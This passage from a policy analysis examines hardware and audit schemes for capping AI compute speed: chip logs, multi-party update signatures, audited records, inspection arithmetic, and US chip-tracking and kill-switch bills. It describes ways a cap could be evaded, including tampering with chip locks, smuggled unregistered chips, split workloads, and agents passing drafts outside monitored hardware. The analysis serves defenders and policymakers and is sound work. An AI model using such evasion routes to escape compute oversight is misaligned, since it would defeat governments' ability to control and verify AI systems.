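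Petrie and Aarne calculate that the log would take about 30 megabytes for a million sources, which is small beside the gigabytes that chips exchange in training. Keeping one minute of one-second counts for each source would increase that to more than 700 megabytes. In inference, the message itself might be a draft of 2,000 tokens, or 8 kilobytes, so the interlocks would have to send only the entries that had changed, or combine many chips into one entry, which Petrie and Aarne suggest for some networks.

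### One AI system or many

A log of this kind shows which chips could have influenced an output, but not whether they did. For inference, this could lead to large overcounts. One chip may serve hundreds of customers at once, but it has a single log entry for all of them. The log therefore attributes to each answer all the work the chip has done since it was last switched on, along with the history of any data it received. If the operator moves conversations between chips to balance the load, the logs of unrelated customers soon merge. The five million separate conversations from the earlier example could then look like one system running at the cap.

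Petrie and Aarne describe a more detailed method that might separate them. The developer declares every operation and the blocks of data it uses, and the guarantee processor recomputes a random sample to check the declarations. The resulting compute graph could in principle show one conversation's path through a shared chip. They also list the length of a model's chain of thought among the properties that future checks might establish. They estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips would produce a gigabyte of these records every second, and that the description language and checking system would take about 20 person-years to create.

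The log can also undercount when agents communicate outside the sealed hardware. For example, one agent may save a draft to an ordinary file server and another may read it there. The second agent's interlock then registers the draft as external data of unknown origin. Petrie and Aarne propose that auditors certify external data as human-made, or that the interlock delay it. A three-month delay would slow anyone trying to disguise one long training run as several short ones, and a delay of a few seconds might be enough to hinder chips working in parallel. Small amounts of data could enter without explanation if the interlock recorded how much.

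These remedies suit training much better than inference. Every customer's prompt is external data, often private, and people would notice a delay of several seconds before each answer. An allowance for small amounts of data would have to cover ordinary prompts, so it would also cover agents' 8-kilobyte drafts. The hardware also could not distinguish a thousand customers from one customer with a thousand accounts. An inspector would need the operator's records to do that.

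### Agreements between governments

*Part III* of the same report (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) distinguishes agreements based on verification from those based on rulesets. With a speed cap based on verification, an owner could still run chips too fast but could not then obtain a valid certificate. With a ruleset, the guarantee processor would prevent the chips from exceeding the cap.

Verification and rulesets need different hardware. For verification, Petrie and Aarne consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient, because a government that wants to cheat in secret risks being caught at the next inspection. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, calls this a covertly adversarial setting. In an openly adversarial setting, the owner doesn't mind being caught, so a ruleset needs an enclosure that disables the chip before anyone can remove the controls. A ruleset also needs compulsory updates, which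 Petrie and Aarne would enforce through temporary licences, as in offline licensing. Each licence would specify the oldest version of the rules that the chip may use.

Whoever controls updates to the guarantee processor controls the chips, so Petrie and Aarne would divide that power. The processor would accept an update only with valid signatures from at least *k* of *n* named parties. If four of five governments had to sign, no government could impose a change alone, and any two could block one. Changing a numerical setting within an agreed range could require fewer signatures than changing the whole system. Governments could treat the cap as such a setting and lower it as AI models came to need less computing.

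There could also be a minimum speed that no later update could remove, which would protect a country against a hostile majority. Petrie and Aarne warn that if this fallback had a security flaw, nobody could fix it without the users' cooperation. Ansari calls this kind of shared control speculative because nobody has built a prototype or settled what happens when a signatory does not respond.

Governments would also have to trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to set a standard design, oversee production and keep a register of chip factories, AI chips and data centres. They mention the old suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and think countries might insist on designing the hardware together. If countries couldn't cooperate that closely, two blocs could each make their own guarantee processor,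 and the device would lock whenever the two processors disagreed. Each bloc could also build its own enclosure, with one placed inside the other. Aarne and Petrie suggest this duplication might raise the extra cost from 5 per cent to 10 per cent, and think the project would still be viable.

### Audited records

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a scheme that works with existing chips. An AI company logs every workload with its GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip used for one hour), the type of chip, the time and the user or owner. It converts the hours to a common unit, such as H100-hours, and sorts the work into categories, the most important being research that makes AI more capable. It then publishes each category's share of the total, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor checks the figures. Dean and Larsen do not think the basic version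 could withstand the pressure to cheat during a slowdown, but they argue that additional measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent.

The scheme aims to change what companies use their chips for. In Dean and Larsen's example, capabilities research falls from 66 to 20 per cent of a company's computing, and 51 per cent goes to serving customers. A company could meet those targets while running its customers' agents faster than before.

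GPU-hours are also a poor measure of speed. A published total of 33.6 million H100-hours for two weeks could mean 100,000 chips running throughout or a million running for 34 hours. The company's log gives the time of each workload, so the auditor could tell the difference, but would still not know how many operations the chips performed. If the 6 per cent is a share of all computing, the error for a company with a million H100s would be 60,000 chips, whose combined peak speed of 6 × 10^19 FLOP/s is more than half of Aguirre's cap.

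Signed counts and times from the chips would supply the operations missing from the log and let the auditor check the log without relying on the company's software. The log would contain information that a flexHEG lacks, because Dean and Larsen want companies to record, for each research job, which agent started it and which other jobs and agents it started. An auditor could use those links to work out which workloads belong to the same system, even when the agents exchange drafts through an ordinary file server.

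## How a cap could be evaded, and how defenders reply

### Chips already in use

Most of the designs above need circuits or enclosures that no chip on the market has. Ansari rates 20 governance mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring R&D, or speculative. On-chip metering and hardware off-switches require R&D, meaning they are technically plausible but nobody has a working prototype. Link limits built into chips are speculative, while physical inspection is deployable now. Ansari surveyed published literature and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed, so chip makers may privately be further along. But Ansari found almost no research on governing inference in particular.

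For the timetable, Ansari relies on Onni Aarne and colleagues, who estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread widely enough. If work began in January 2027, the chips would be widespread enough between mid-2032 and early 2035. Governments can impose such features only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari expects that leverage to weaken by about 2032 on a pessimistic view or 2036 on an optimistic one.

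Old chips are a bigger problem for a speed cap than for a limit on the largest training runs. Each generation of models tends to need more computing power than the last, so old chips become less useful for training at the frontier. But a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s is fixed, so 100,000 H100s will still be able to reach it in 2035 if they work.

Defenders can reply that firmware, such as Petrie's licensing update, would reach chips that customers already own. But firmware offers weaker security. RAND's researchers, whom Ansari cites, found that the H100's protections were meant for clouds shared by several customers and don't defend the chip's own operation against physical attack. A government could start with firmware and audited records and move to purpose-built chips later, but its cap would be easiest to break in the early years.

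### Owners with physical access

Rohlf (2024), a security engineer, compares these schemes to digital rights management, the locks that publishers put on films and games. In both cases a company hands over a device and relies on it to enforce rules set by someone other than its owner. Rohlf expects a hostile state to buy many chips, search their firmware for flaws and try to steal the source code. He acknowledges that the protected section of the iPhone has held up well, but thinks attackers would put far more effort into breaking a lock that enforces export controls. Flaws would also be harder to fix, because the adversary would have the chips.

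The record of confidential computing partly supports this view. Ansari notes that researchers repeatedly broke the protections of Intel's SGX, an early system for shielding programs from the rest of a computer. Recent tests also found flaws in systems built on TrustZone, chip designer Arm's equivalent. Designers of such systems generally don't try to stop sophisticated physical attacks.

The comparison with films is imperfect because somebody who breaks the lock on a film can give everyone a copy, while somebody who unlocks one AI chip in a laboratory has only one fast chip. Rohlf accepts that this matters, and argues that the cost of an attack must rise at least in proportion to the number of chips. A lock with a different secret in each chip might meet that requirement, but a lock with a software flaw shared by every chip would not.

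Ansari's reply to the objection depends on who the attacker is:

| Attacker | Likely attack | What the defence must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Altered firmware, disguised workloads | Make cheating cost more than complying |
| Well-funded non-state group | Physical attacks on selected chips | Make cheating cost more than complying |
| State | Laboratory work on single chips, or a backdoor added during manufacture | Leave evidence that inspectors can find |

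This scheme does not require any lock to be perfect. For states, Ansari asks only for tamper-evidence, which Petrie and Aarne also consider enough for verification, and compares it to the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear safeguards. However, Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors give Petrie's small security blocks enough room for defences against the middle group.

Some arithmetic shows how much inspections could achieve. Suppose an operator has a million H100s, each throttled to a tenth of its full speed, so that together they just meet Aguirre's cap. To double the system's speed, the operator has to unlock a share *x* of them:

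0.1 × (1 − x) + x = 0.2, so x ≈ 0.11.

If an operator unlocks about 111,000 chips and tampering always leaves a mark, an inspector who examines 26 chips at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip. A more cautious operator might unlock only 10,000, which would raise the speed by 9 per cent, and the inspector would then need to examine about 300 chips for the same chance.

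Tamper-evidence therefore looks like a good standard, but it has three complications. A backdoor added at the factory would leave no marks, so inspectors would have to compare sample chips with the approved design. Marks also show only that somebody opened a chip, not how fast it ran afterwards. Finding them at the next inspection may be enough for a training run that lasts months, but a very fast group of AI agents could do a great deal in the week before an inspection. Finally, the number of chips an attacker has to alter is falling. Ansari considers it implausible that even a state would alter thousands of chips one by one, but 2,900 of NVIDIA's Rubin chips can reach the cap in 4-bit arithmetic.

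### Unregistered chips

Random inspections work only if the inspector has a list of all the chips. Rohlf points out that locks offer no protection if an adversary can get equally fast chips that have no locks.

Many chips are already missing from any list that the US government could write. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, put the restricted NVIDIA chips that have ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. If each H100-class chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling (an assumption), then

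1.5 GW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 1.1 million chips,

1.1 million × 10^15 FLOP/s ≈ 10^21 FLOP/s.

That is about ten times Aguirre's cap. The figure would be higher if many of the chips are newer models, which perform more operations per watt. The chips presumably belong to many owners at many sites and so don't form one system, but a tenth of them would be enough for a system running at the cap.

Smuggling on this scale leaves traces in public trade statistics, which SemiAnalysis used to detect it. This is encouraging for defenders. By value, China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan records as exports to China. Taiwan lists the country it ships a server to, while China lists the country that made it, so only China counts a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia as trade between the two. The gap includes ordinary servers, but Nanos and colleagues calculate an average price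 of $350,000 to $450,000 for servers that come through Malaysia and Indonesia, which suggests that many contain AI chips. Inspectors can use trade figures to estimate roughly how many chips are missing, but they also need to know where the chips are.

Electricity use could help reveal undeclared data centres, and Ansari suggests monitoring power supplies and using infrared images to find them. On the same assumption, 100,000 H100s would draw 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide. But this will get harder to detect as chips improve. In 4-bit arithmetic, 11,000 B200s can reach the cap, and at an assumed 2 kilowatts each they would draw only 22 megawatts. Power readings also can't distinguish AI from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often they would raise false alarms.

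A treaty that let China keep these chips might lead it to declare some of them. Their owners have good reason to hide them from the United States while export controls make them contraband, but the Chinese government may know where many of them are. The United States would still have to check that the declaration was complete.

### Split workloads and better algorithms

An operator could also keep every registered cluster within the rules and still break the cap overall. In a game-theoretic analysis that Ansari cites, RAND described how a developer could have disguised the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 operations each. Inference is easier to split because the parts need to exchange little data. Slightly more than 100 clusters, each just below Aguirre's licensing threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s, could together reach 10^20 FLOP/s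 while their agents sent one another text over the ordinary internet.

No chip can detect this alone, so the usual answer is to identify the customers. Banks already have to identify theirs, partly because money launderers split large payments into small ones. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim under which cloud companies would track each customer's chip-hours without looking at the customer's data or code, with warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold. The companies would need to share their totals to catch somebody who rents from several of them. The method doesn't cover people who own their chips, and a customer can move to a country without such rules.

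Better algorithms are harder to counter, because they let an operator get more from the permitted operations without breaking any rule. If language models improved at the 2.5-fold yearly rate that Aguirre cites for image recognition, a fixed cap would allow 150 to 1,500 times as much useful work after the 5.5 to 8 years that new chips need to arrive and spread.

Governments could lower the cap to compensate, and a flexHEG would let them do so without replacing hardware. But a lower cap is easier to break. At a cap of 10^18 FLOP/s, a violator would need only about 1,000 unregistered H100s, which would draw 1.4 megawatts, and the restricted chips in China would amount to about 1,000 times the cap. A lower cap would also cover more legitimate users. Ansari cites Puri's warning that thresholds low enough to stop attacks by miniature AI systems would disrupt many harmless academic and business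 uses, and concludes that regulators will eventually have to supplement limits on computing with tests of what AI systems can do. That seems right for inference speed too, since the same number of operations yields more capability every year.

### Privacy and control

Other critics think the approach requires too much control, even if it works. Mueller argues that AI computing is just distributed computing, so governing it as a general capability would mean controlling all distributed computing, which is unrealistic. Ansari regards this argument as the strongest sceptical position in the literature.

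The usual comparison with nuclear material is weak on this point. A government can guard uranium without watching the homes and factories that use nuclear electricity, whereas AI chips do the general-purpose work themselves. One chip may draft a letter and help plan a cyberattack a second later, and nobody has shown how to identify the dangerous work without also inspecting a lot of harmless work.

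*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defends Plan A, a proposed agreement on AI between the United States and China. Chip factories, buyers and data centres would register with governments and admit inspectors, and the chips would eventually carry software that let either country halt their work. The post compares this to American rules on drugs such as Xanax, which create a lot of paperwork for factories and pharmacies but have not produced a police state. It acknowledges that the software might not be ready in time, in which case the plan would have to rely on cruder kill switches.

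The author also argues that governments could leave phones and laptops alone, because training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of all such devices in the world. This argument is weaker for inference, because separate machines can run separate copies of a small model without exchanging much data.

Whether the Xanax comparison holds for a speed cap depends on how governments define speed. Inspectors could check a cap on peak speed with only a list of chips, which is no more intrusive than counting pills. Aguirre's more precise definition would spare data centres that serve unrelated customers, but checking it would require knowing which outputs influenced which others, and those outputs include private conversations. A flexHEG could do some of the checking without showing the contents to an inspector, although Ansari thinks no design can offer both perfect privacy and perfect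 verification.

Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist any system that lets a few chip-producing states disable those chips remotely, and so rates remote disablement as politically speculative.

### Chip tracking and the bills in Congress

The US chip industry and Congress are already arguing about whether governance features are feasible, but over tracking where chips are rather than how fast they run. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to show that advanced AI chips have not reached forbidden destinations. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

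Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsors the bill, gave MIT Technology Review a different account in November. He said NVIDIA's representatives had responded to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's questions.

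The technical evidence favours Foster. A server at a known location sends a chip a challenge and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen such servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. Dorsey (2026) reports in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated the method on H100s. The method would help with a register of chips, but the reply contains no information about the chip's speed.

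The bill would not introduce a throttle either. Its supporters' list of myths and facts, *The Chip Security Act*, says that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches. The bill also lets the Commerce Department choose among methods, including "periodic" audits. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that owners could move chips before an expected inspection. The same weakness would undermine the random sampling described above.

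On 3 December 2026, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that the text could appear within days. The Act is not yet law. NVIDIA has said it will require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits.

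A second bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, does concern speed. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The bill would cover models that cost at least $100 million to train, with fines of up to $20 million a day (James, *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, 2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new members take their seats in January (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). Developers could presumably comply using their own software, so the bill would not create a hardware limit that a foreign government could verify.

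An international limit looks further away. In September 2026 President Trump rejected an industry proposal to slow the development of frontier models. Hsiao (2026) reports in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that even the executive behind the proposal conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China might not be achievable.

Foster plans to go further than either bill in 2027 and require advanced chips to have a licence to operate. A system would check the licence before a chip could connect. That would bring US law close to offline licensing, but the licence would limit a chip's speed only if Congress wrote a speed limit into it.
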